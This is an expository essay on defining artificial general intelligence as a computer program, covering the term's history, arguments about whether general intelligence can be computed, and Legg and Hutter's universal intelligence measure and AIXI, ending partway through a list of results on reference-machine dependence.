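# Defining artificial general intelligence as a computer program

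## What the term means and what counts as a program

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence whose abilities are roughly as broad as a human's. A single AGI system would be able to handle problems in many fields, including problems its makers did not prepare it for. Most AI products since the 1950s could do only the one kind of task they were built or trained for. A chess program, for example, cannot read an X-ray. Researchers call such products narrow AI, and they adopted the term AGI largely to name the opposite.

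People disagree about how many tasks an AGI must handle and how well, whether it must learn, and whether the term applies to a computer program, the neural network inside it, or a whole product with its tools. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the dispute over whether AGI exists, is near or is even possible to people using different definitions without saying so. That probably does explain much of the dispute, but two people can share a definition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

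### Where the term comes from

The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted machines with the general capacity of the human mind. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel recount how the early attempts fell short and most of the field turned instead to well-bounded problems. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came later, from outside the field.

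The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each upset the military balance between great powers. He defined the AI he had in mind as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include organising a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The definition depends mainly on whether a system can replace the human brain in such jobs.

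A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, with the working title "Real AI", by researchers who still pursued the old goal. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he thought the title too edgy because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper which Legg co-authored, dates the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* puts it at "2002 or so". Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel heard of it only years afterwards.

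Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the first chapter of the 2007 book that spread the term, describes the aim as "a software program that can solve a variety of complex problems" in a variety of domains, and that controls itself, with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own. Burnell and colleagues quote another wording from the same book, which describes "AI systems" that have some self-understanding and self-control and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. The book therefore already used both "program" and "system" for the same idea. Pennachin and Goertzel also insist that only a system capable of learning can achieve intelligence.

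The narrow AI of the day included programs for chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed from the late 1950s, was also narrow despite its name. It broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one, and it solved the Towers of Hanoi and some arithmetic puzzles. Pennachin and Goertzel deny that these are general problems, because the program did no learning, and they attribute the small range of problems it could handle to its rigid procedure.

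Combining narrow programs does not produce generality either, at least in the view of the people who took up the term. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes a hypothetical team that joins many of the best narrow programs into one "Kludge AI". The result is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Many people have that profile too, as the essay acknowledges, so uneven performance alone does not rule out generality. The Kludge AI lacks the capacity to solve more or less arbitrary problems and to apply what it learns in one domain to another.

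### Generality, level, and two things AGI is not

Generality is the breadth of tasks or environments a system can handle, which is separate from how well it handles each one. Musser illustrates the difference with two examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article prompted by OpenAI's suggestion that AGI may have arrived. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it does arithmetic better than any person and does nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were barely articulate but general, because a user could ask for almost anything and get some sort of attempt.

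Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes from this that AGI arrived with those early models. Whether he is right depends on if the definition sets a minimum level of performance as well as a minimum breadth, and most definitions set both. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes how Morris and colleagues (2023) graded systems by performance and separately sorted them into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected that breadth also comes in degrees, and proposed five levels of it. Their objection seems sound, because a program that plays forty board games is broader than a chess program but far from general, and a two-way split has no category for it.

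Human intelligence is far from completely general. Pennachin and Goertzel note that most of us estimate probabilities badly in the abstract and much better when the same problem comes in a familiar social setting. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses this lack of generality to criticise the term AGI. It argues that a definition that takes humanity as its only target cannot claim to be general, and that one claiming true generality runs into the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning or optimisation method works best for every problem. The first objection is fair as a complaint about vocabulary, but the second is weaker than it seems because hardly anyone asks an AGI to be the best at every conceivable problem. Wang and Goertzel had already limited the claim to various "though not necessarily all possible" environments,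 with solutions that need not be optimal.

AGI differs from superintelligence, which means a system that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all mental tasks. The two are easy to confuse because, as Gubrud reasoned in his paper, a machine that matched human intelligence would probably surpass it. Such a machine would not tire or lose concentration, it would have direct access to calculators and databases, and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of education. But Gubrud's conclusion is a prediction about what would follow from AGI, and on many definitions a system with an ordinary adult's ability in every field would count as an AGI while plainly not being a superintelligence.

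Consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, is also a separate matter. *Nanotechnology and International Security* states that the systems in question need not be conscious. Goertzel avoided the rival label "strong AI" partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis of John Searle's about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. However, Wang and Goertzel report that a chapter by Antonio Chella and Riccardo Manzotti concludes that consciousness is necessary for general intelligence. That is a claim about what it takes to achieve AGI, so even if it is true, a definition can leave consciousness out, just as a definition of "bird" can leave out hearts although every bird has one.

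### Program, model, harness and system

Take a chatbot that can search the web, and suppose somebody asks it who won last night's football match.

An algorithm is a step-by-step method, independent of any particular programming language. Long division is one, and either a computer or a child with a pencil can carry it out. A program is a finite set of instructions that expresses one or more algorithms in a form a computer can carry out. It is distinct from the machine that runs it, so if a company moves its chatbot to a different data centre, the hardware changes but the program stays the same.

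The core of the chatbot is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the trained network is called the model. The model takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The chatbot picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. The model is an unusual program because nobody wrote its weights by hand, but it fits the definition because it consists of a finite list of numbers and fixed instructions for the arithmetic.

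The model alone cannot look anything up, and the match took place after its training ended. The harness makes up for this. It is the ordinary software around the model, which gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, and with the football question it works like this:

- The harness puts the user's question after some standing instructions, one of which explains how to request a search, and runs the model on the whole text.
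- The model's output is a search request in the agreed format.
- The harness recognises the format, passes the query to a search engine and adds the results to the text.
- The harness runs the model again. This time the output contains the score, and the harness displays it to the user.

The system is everything that produces the behaviour being judged: the model, harness, tools and hardware. The environment is whatever the program acts on and receives observations from, which here means the web and the person asking.

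Distinguishing these things matters because people readily credit a test result to the wrong one. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the chatbot can search the internet during the test, its score measures how well it searches and is little evidence of what it remembers. "AGI is a program" is similarly ambiguous. "Program" could mean the model alone or the model with its harness, and where to draw that boundary is disputed. It cannot mean the hardware, since a program by definition excludes the machine that runs it.

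### What a system does and how it does it

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued in 1982 that we should separate what a system computes from how it computes it. For example, one machine might add numbers in decimal and carry the ones, another might add them in binary, and a third might count beads. All three compute the same thing, and we can describe what they compute without describing their methods.

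A performance definition of AGI depends only on what a system does, while a mechanism definition requires certain internal processes, such as learning or forming explanations. Suppose two chatbots practice a new card game for a week and end up playing it equally well. Practice changes the first chatbot's weights. The second's weights stay the same, but its harness saves notes on the game and feeds them back in at every turn. A performance definition does not distinguish between them, but under a mechanism definition that requires lasting change in the model itself, only the first has learned.

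Gubrud's definition is mostly about performance. His systems need not resemble the brain as long as they can replace it at work, although his phrase about the brain's "complexity and speed" refers to its machinery. Pennachin and Goertzel combine performance, in the form of problem-solving, with the program's own thoughts and feelings. Burnell and colleagues deliberately choose performance, citing Marr. Learning is one of the ten mental faculties they want to measure, but they would judge it by results. They start from human faculties because psychologists and neuroscientists have studied those for decades. They don't present the list as a complete account of cognition, since some human processes may be irrelevant in machines, and machines may well have processes that people lack.

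The best argument for performance definitions is practical. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the defence, if a system does expert-level work across a wide range of paid mental labour, demanding some further inner quality starts to look like metaphysics getting in the way of an obvious fact. The paper also points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party claiming success usually picks the set and can widen or narrow it after the results are in. The Kludge AI would pass any test whose tasks happened to match its components. A mechanism definition avoids this problem, but it requires someone to look inside the system and know which process to look for.

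### What a definition is for

Defining AGI is hard partly because people want a definition for different purposes. One is to classify cases such as the calculator, the early language model and the Kludge AI, and to explain why each does or doesn't count as AGI. A definition can do this well and still allow for degrees and borderline cases.

A definition can also guide research. Wang and Goertzel expect a theory of AGI to help engineers set objectives, milestones and methods of evaluation. Some vagueness does little harm for this purpose. MIRI point out that people did useful work on self-driving cars before anyone had defined the term precisely, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* considers the similar reply that definitions which misuse the word "general" may still serve as "North Stars" for the field. But researchers can still choose the wrong goal.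 In 1958 Newell and colleagues thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". By the late 1990s, a machine that could only play chess had beaten the world champion.

The most demanding use of a definition of AGI is to trigger a decision, as when a contract or a safety rule takes effect once AGI exists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* judges definitions by whether an adjudicator could use them to settle a claim that AGI has arrived. This requires tasks and thresholds fixed beforehand, preferably by someone other than the claimant. MIRI accepts rough working definitions, which is sensible in research but of little help to a judge interpreting a contract.

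Defining AGI as a computer program raises three questions. The first is whether a program can be generally intelligent at all, or whether general intelligence needs something that no set of instructions can supply. The second is which properties would identify such a program, if one is possible. The third is how changing the definition would affect judgments about today's systems and the forecasts and contracts that rely on the term.

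## Whether general intelligence can be a program at all

Humans are generally intelligent, so if a program could do everything a human brain does, a program could be generally intelligent too. The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as we like, given enough time and memory.
2. Human thinking is a physical process.
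3. A sufficiently accurate simulation of thinking is itself thinking.
4. Therefore some program can think as broadly as a human does.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Few scientists deny that thinking is physical, and Brock (2024) notes in *Intelligence as Computation* that materialism, the belief that everything in the mind happens through physical processes, currently dominates science. Brock objects to treating the brain as separate from the body, since the retina, for example, starts processing an image before the signal reaches the rest of the brain. This doesn't weaken the argument, because a simulation can include the eyes, the rest of the body and the room around it. Most of the dispute is about what computers can simulate and whether a simulation of thinking would really think.

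### What a computer can simulate

In 1936 Alan Turing described imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He showed that one of them, the universal machine, can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. Ordinary computers are universal in the same sense, apart from their limited memory. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a step-by-step method with pencil and paper. Nobody can strictly prove this, because "step-by-step method" is an informal idea, but attempts to make it exact have all led to the same set of computable functions.

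The thesis is about calculation, and a brain might do something other than calculate, so the argument needs a stronger claim about physics. In 1985 the Oxford physicist David Deutsch proposed such a claim, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carried in abridged form, he states that some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate, in arbitrarily fine detail, everything that the laws of physics require objects to do. He concludes that AGI must be possible, even though he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years.

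The philosopher John Searle objected to this sort of reasoning. People once compared the mind to steam engines and later to telegraph systems, and he thought the computer was just the latest metaphor. Deutsch answers that universality is not a metaphor because it follows from the known laws of physics. He seems right that the cases differ, because a computer can simulate both a steam engine and a telegraph, but a steam engine can't behave like a telegraph. Still, Deutsch's principle could turn out to be false if the brain uses undiscovered physics.

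Quantum physics alone would not prevent general intelligence from being a program. A quantum computer can do some calculations much faster than an ordinary one, but an ordinary computer can reproduce its results given enough time. Brock similarly says that digital, analog and quantum computation have equal power in principle, although some problems are much easier to solve with one than with the others in practice.

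### Penrose and mathematical insight

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, accepts that the brain is physical but denies that a computer could simulate everything it does. He argues from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931:

- Take any fixed set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers, of the kind a computer could apply.
- Gödel showed how to construct a statement that the rules cannot prove if they are consistent, and which is true in that case.
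- A mathematician who knows that the rules are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, can see that this statement is true.
- The mathematician therefore knows something that the rules cannot prove, and the same goes for any other set of rules we might choose.

*Paradigms for computation*, an essay on how people's ideas about computation have changed, quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians are not using "a knowably sound calculation procedure" to find out what is true. But they could still be using a procedure that is not knowably sound. The brain might run a program that is sound but too complicated for anyone to verify, or one that sometimes makes mistakes. The second possibility fits the evidence better, since mathematicians do publish false proofs. Penrose responds that mathematicians can recognise and correct their errors, but a program could also check its work without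 being infallible.

Penrose suggests that the brain does what no computer program can by using unknown physics that connects quantum theory with gravity. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose may still regard thought as a kind of computation, but one a Turing machine can't do. So if Penrose were right, engineers might still be able to build an AGI from different hardware. Deutsch writes in the Oxford Martin School essay that he and most researchers in quantum computation find such explanations of the brain implausible, but he doesn't give his reasons. The Gödel argument also sets a strange standard for general intelligence, since most people are generally intelligent but have never understood a Gödel statement.

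### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that engineers cannot emulate human intelligence on a computer because they have no adequate mathematical model to program into it. They regard the human brain and nervous system as a complex system whose parts and interactions keep changing, which constantly responds to its surroundings, and in which a tiny difference can grow into a large one. Mathematicians have no equations that predict such systems accurately.

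This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon write a generally intelligent program by modelling a brain, but it does not show that no such program exists. A later theory may describe what present-day mathematics cannot. More importantly, the simulation does not need to be perfect. Suppose a simulated brain started in the same state as a particular woman's and, because of small errors, was thinking about something different from her an hour later. It would have failed to predict her thoughts, but it could still be as intelligent as she is. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that the errors would destroy the intelligence itself, which is harder than showing that they would make the simulation think differently from one person.

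### Whether simulated thinking is thinking

A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and Searle used examples like this to argue that a simulation of a mind need not be a mind, however accurate it is. But simulating some processes does carry them out. If a computer simulates an adding machine adding 17 and 25, it produces 42 and has really added the numbers. A storm's effects depend on actual water and wind, whereas addition is the same whether it is done in decimal, in binary or with beads.

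Much of what people use intelligence for resembles addition in this respect. If a simulated mathematician finds a proof, it is a real proof that other mathematicians can read. If a simulated engineer designs a bridge, a construction firm can build it. Other mental processes might be more like the storm. Whether a simulation of pain hurts, for example, is a question about consciousness, which a definition of AGI can leave out.

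Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese Room of 1980, is about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the rulebook, follows its instructions for producing other shapes, and passes those out. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but the man understands none of the Chinese. Since the man does just what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program, whatever the program is, cannot be enough for understanding.

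The systems reply is that Searle looks for understanding in the wrong place. The man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and the system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. He is like the hardware in the chatbot example, and nobody expects the chips in a data centre to understand Chinese separately from the program they run.

Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. This reply isn't decisive, because a man who carried out billions of memorised rules might support a second set of abilities to which he had no conscious access, much as he has none to the part of his brain that keeps him balanced. We can't tell from the thought experiment whether that would amount to understanding, since both sides rely on intuition about a man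 doing something no human could do.

Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If his argument succeeds, it therefore defeats a mechanism definition of AGI that requires understanding in his sense, but it does not affect performance definitions. A defender of performance definitions can replace the premise that simulated thinking is thinking with a weaker one, which Searle does not dispute, that an accurate simulation of a person would produce the same sort of results as a person.

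People still use both arguments against current systems. In the preprint *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, for example, Bui (2025) draws on Searle and Gödel to argue that neural networks cannot achieve genuine understanding at any scale. Bui also outlines what real machine intelligence would require, so the objection is to one type of program, although Searle's argument, if it works at all, applies to every type.

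### Symbols and neural networks

Newell and Simon, who built the General Problem Solver, made a more specific claim in 1976. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Such a system is a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns that can stand for things, and processes that combine, copy, change and delete them. For example, a computer might store the sentence "the key is in the drawer" as a structure of symbols and use it to plan a search. Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean roughly the range of intelligent behaviour that we see in people.

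"Sufficient" means that any symbol system of adequate size could become generally intelligent if someone organised it in the right way. This is close to the conclusion of the simulation argument, since a universal computer is a symbol system and organising it in the right way amounts to running the right program. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a human, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. The simulation argument doesn't support this second claim, because a computer can simulate a brain whether or not the brain itself works with symbols, just as it can simulate a storm.

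Whether trained neural networks refute the necessity claim depends on which symbols count. Usually no single weight in a network stands for a key or a drawer, but the network runs on a digital computer that manipulates symbols for numbers, and a language model's text is itself made of symbols. If manipulating symbols for numbers is enough, every program on a digital computer satisfies the hypothesis, and we learn nothing from it about how to build an AGI. If the symbols must stand for things in the world and take part in explicit reasoning, the hypothesis is a substantial claim, and a generally intelligent network that reasoned without such symbols would refute it.

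Neural networks do not restrict the range of possible programs much either. Guerzhoy notes that sufficiently large networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, according to mathematical results called universal approximation theorems. This means only that suitable weights exist, and training still has to find them.

### Finding the program

An intelligent program could exist even if no one were able to find it. Guerzhoy reports that a surprising number of objections to language models, including some that sound like claims of impossibility, are really claims that a model could not learn the right program from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy's examples include Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack an internal model of how the world works. A large network could contain such a model, so the open question is whether training on text would produce it.

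Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious objection of this kind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but they claim to prove that finding one by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a million steps when n is 20, and more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe when n is 300.

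Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D. Each example is a pair: a situation, written as a string of n zeros and ones, and something a human might do in that situation. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

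Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation drawn from D, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a human might display in s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat that chance. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her probability of success can't shrink faster than that either.

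The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies pairs consisting of a string and a one-bit answer, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always gives the right answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable. Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method:

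- She could feed it the pairs from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
- She could test the resulting program on fresh pairs, repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
- If the best program clearly beat a coin flip, she would know that the perfect program existed. If none did, she could conclude with high confidence that it didn't.

A fast learning method would provide a fast solution to a puzzle that has none, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems produced in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that differ greatly from human minds, however impressive they look. They draw the same conclusion about systems meant to reproduce only substantial parts of cognition, such as language and reasoning.

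Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof changes the meaning of D halfway through. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows D to be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. A learning method that works on human behaviour might fail completely on the pairs from the puzzle. Dr. Ingenia could not then use it to solve the puzzle, and there would be no contradiction. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn everything that a short, fast program can do, which computer scientists already accepted.

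Guerzhoy shows that the proof must be wrong by replacing "human behaviour" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The proof goes through exactly as before, yet neural networks have learned to classify those photographs. It would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. The mistake resembles arguing that a particular puzzle must be hard because puzzles of that type are hard in general. Learning methods succeeded on photographs because their structure suited the regularities in photographs, and human behaviour has plenty of regularities too. For instance, people's chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess.

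Guerzhoy doubts that van Rooij and colleagues could repair the proof by finding some unlearnable part of human behaviour. One candidate is following algorithms with pencil and paper, since some algorithms scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. If the data include the person's written working, learning becomes easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, no machine can predict the result, but neither could another human, and nobody would conclude that this human lacks general intelligence.

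I think Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands, though he notes that he has not proved the opposite. Human behaviour might still be intractable to learn for some other reason. The theorem's low standard also counts against applying it to real systems, since it is supposed to rule out even a slight advantage over chance. A random string of characters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, and chatbots give sensible replies far more often than that. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that real situations contain much more than a typed question and that rigorous tests expose errors humans wouldn't make. Such errors would show that a system is imperfectly human-like, but not that it does no better than chance.

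The theorem's task also differs from building AGI, because Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce human behaviour, whereas many definitions of AGI would include a system that solved the same range of problems in an entirely different way. Intractability also concerns how the required computing resources grow as problems get larger, so the theorem doesn't establish how large a problem engineers can solve in practice.

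Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from human origins. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either an astronomically unlikely event happened here or most computer scientists are wrong to believe P ≠ NP, the unproven assumption that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. This fairly challenges the view that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not produce humans by learning from a record of human behaviour.

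### What the existence argument leaves out

Even if every premise is true, the simulation argument only guarantees that some program imitates a human brain in enough detail. Nobody knows how to write that program, and the argument can't be used to tell whether a quite different program, such as a chatbot, is also generally intelligent. Universality doesn't help distinguish intelligent programs from others, because a computer that could run an AGI can also run a calculator program. Brock accordingly treats intelligence as a subset of all possible computations that depends on principles researchers have yet to determine. Deutsch doubts that anyone could specify the right program's outputs, and the researcher Michael Timothy Bennett questions whether software can be intelligent apart from the hardware that interprets it. A definition of AGI has to identify a property that intelligent programs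 have and others lack, which the simulation argument doesn't provide.

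## Defining the program by the goals it can achieve

One view is that intelligent programs share the ability to achieve many different goals. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and other experts and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula that gives a score to every possible agent, meaning anything that receives information and chooses actions. This performance definition therefore covers programs, dogs and people.

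### How the measure works

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that every agent understands instructions, which is also why dog trainers use treats.

One example is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The agent then observes how the coins landed and earns a reward if it guessed correctly. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results will eventually do better than one that doesn't.

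The formula adds up the agent's results across all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in light of the same history.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every computable environment whose rewards never total more than 1. An environment is computable if a program could work out its probabilities.
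- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the final score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure every program's length on one universal Turing machine, the reference machine.

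The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these numbers, but its next value is 58, which nobody would call the intelligent answer. With these weights, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

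Legg and Hutter show that the measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue, since many environments have simple regularities that it can exploit. It scores higher still if it remembers more of the past or plans further ahead.

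The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent if it scored well across environments, and they say the same of Searle's Chinese Room. Anyone who wants to exclude such systems needs a definition based on how the program works.

### AIXI, the highest-scoring agent

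Hutter had already described an agent called AIXI in 2000, and the measure is derived from that work. AIXI has the highest possible score, and it chooses each action as follows:

- It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and begins by giving simpler ones more probability, using the weights above.
- After each observation it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the probability of the others.
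- It considers every possible course of action and what would follow under each hypothesis.
- It takes the action that leads to the greatest expected total reward.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI doesn't need a separate instruction to explore. Trying something new already has a high expected value if it is likely to reveal how to get more reward later.

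The agent that does best on average can still lose in a particular environment. Suppose a man points to a series of $10 notes, asks "Yes or no?" each time, and gives you the note if you say yes. By the thirteenth round you have noticed the pattern, but he plans to shoot anyone who says yes in that round. Legg and Hutter say that yes is still the intelligent answer, and that a less intelligent person who missed the pattern might survive by luck.

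No computer can run AIXI. To find an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, we would have to know whether any shorter program also describes it, but some of those programs never finish, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives the same reason for why the measure is incomputable. Even if we knew all the complexities, considering every possible future would be hopelessly slow.

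AIXI is therefore not a program, which is a problem if we want to define AGI as one, but programs can get arbitrarily close to its score. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* using a table that stores AIXI's actions for the first k steps. If k is large enough, the rewards after step k hardly affect the score. Such a table exists mathematically, but the proof gives no practical way to fill it in.

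Practical approximations consider fewer hypotheses and sample possible futures instead of checking them all. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a version that learned, without being told the rules, to play noughts and crosses, simplified poker and a Pac-Man game in which it saw only part of the maze. These environments are very small compared with an office or a city. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, acknowledged that algorithms that scale up remain elusive and that this theory is not the main driver of modern AI.

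Genewein and colleagues see a possible connection between AIXI and language models. AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner, and training a large network to predict text from across the internet may approximate the predictor. A developer would then need to add planning, and it is an open question how well current harnesses and training methods do this. The researchers also caution against comparing AIXI directly with a trained model, because AIXI starts with no experience. It is fairer to compare AIXI with the method that trained the model, or to compare the model with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

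### The choice of reference machine

Universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine, and a different choice can change which of two agents is more intelligent. This makes the measure less objective than it looks, even though it is based on mathematics and not on anyone's choice of test questions.

In a simplified example, there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits on the first reference machine. A specialist gets full reward in A and none in B or C, while a generalist gets half the possible reward in all three. On a second reference machine the complexities are reversed, so that A has the longest program and C the shortest.

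| Environment | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |

On the first machine the specialist scores 0.5 and the generalist scores 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.4375, so the specialist is more intelligent. On the second machine, with both agents unchanged, the specialist's score falls to 0.125 while the generalist's is still 0.4375.

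The choice of universal machine can change scores greatly, even though a well-known theorem limits how much it changes complexities. Any universal machine can run another's programs if we add a translator, so switching machines changes a complexity by no more than the translator's length. That difference is unimportant when we measure a string of a billion bits, but it matters much more here because each extra bit of complexity halves a weight. In the example, the complexities change by at most two bits, so a score can change by a factor of up to four, and the specialist's score falls by exactly that factor. With a 100-bit translator, a score could change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰.

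*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the related criticism that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. Bill Hibbard goes further in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), noting that for any environment, some reference machine gives that environment so much weight that it practically determines every agent's score.

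Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings could depend on the machine. Leike and Hutter proved how bad the dependence can get, and their argument uses an environment that threatens the agent. Choose any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but after the first departure from it the agent gets no reward ever again. Now choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that AIXI starts out about 99% confident that the threat is real:

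- If AIXI departs from the policy, there is a 99% chance that it gets nothing from then on. Even if it would get the maximum reward of 1 otherwise, it can expect only about 0.01.
- If following the policy promises more than that, AIXI follows it.
- While it does so, its observations are just what they would be if there were no threat. Its confidence never falls, and it never finds out whether the threat was real.

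Leike and Hutter call this starting point a dogmatic prior. It could make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, even though flipping a coin would get half of them right. They derive several results about the intelligence measure:

- An AIXI built with one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when we measure it with another.
- For any AIXI, some reference machine gives it a score near 0 while other agents score near 1. The trick is to put nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes AIXI's first action and rewards every alternative.
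- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like.

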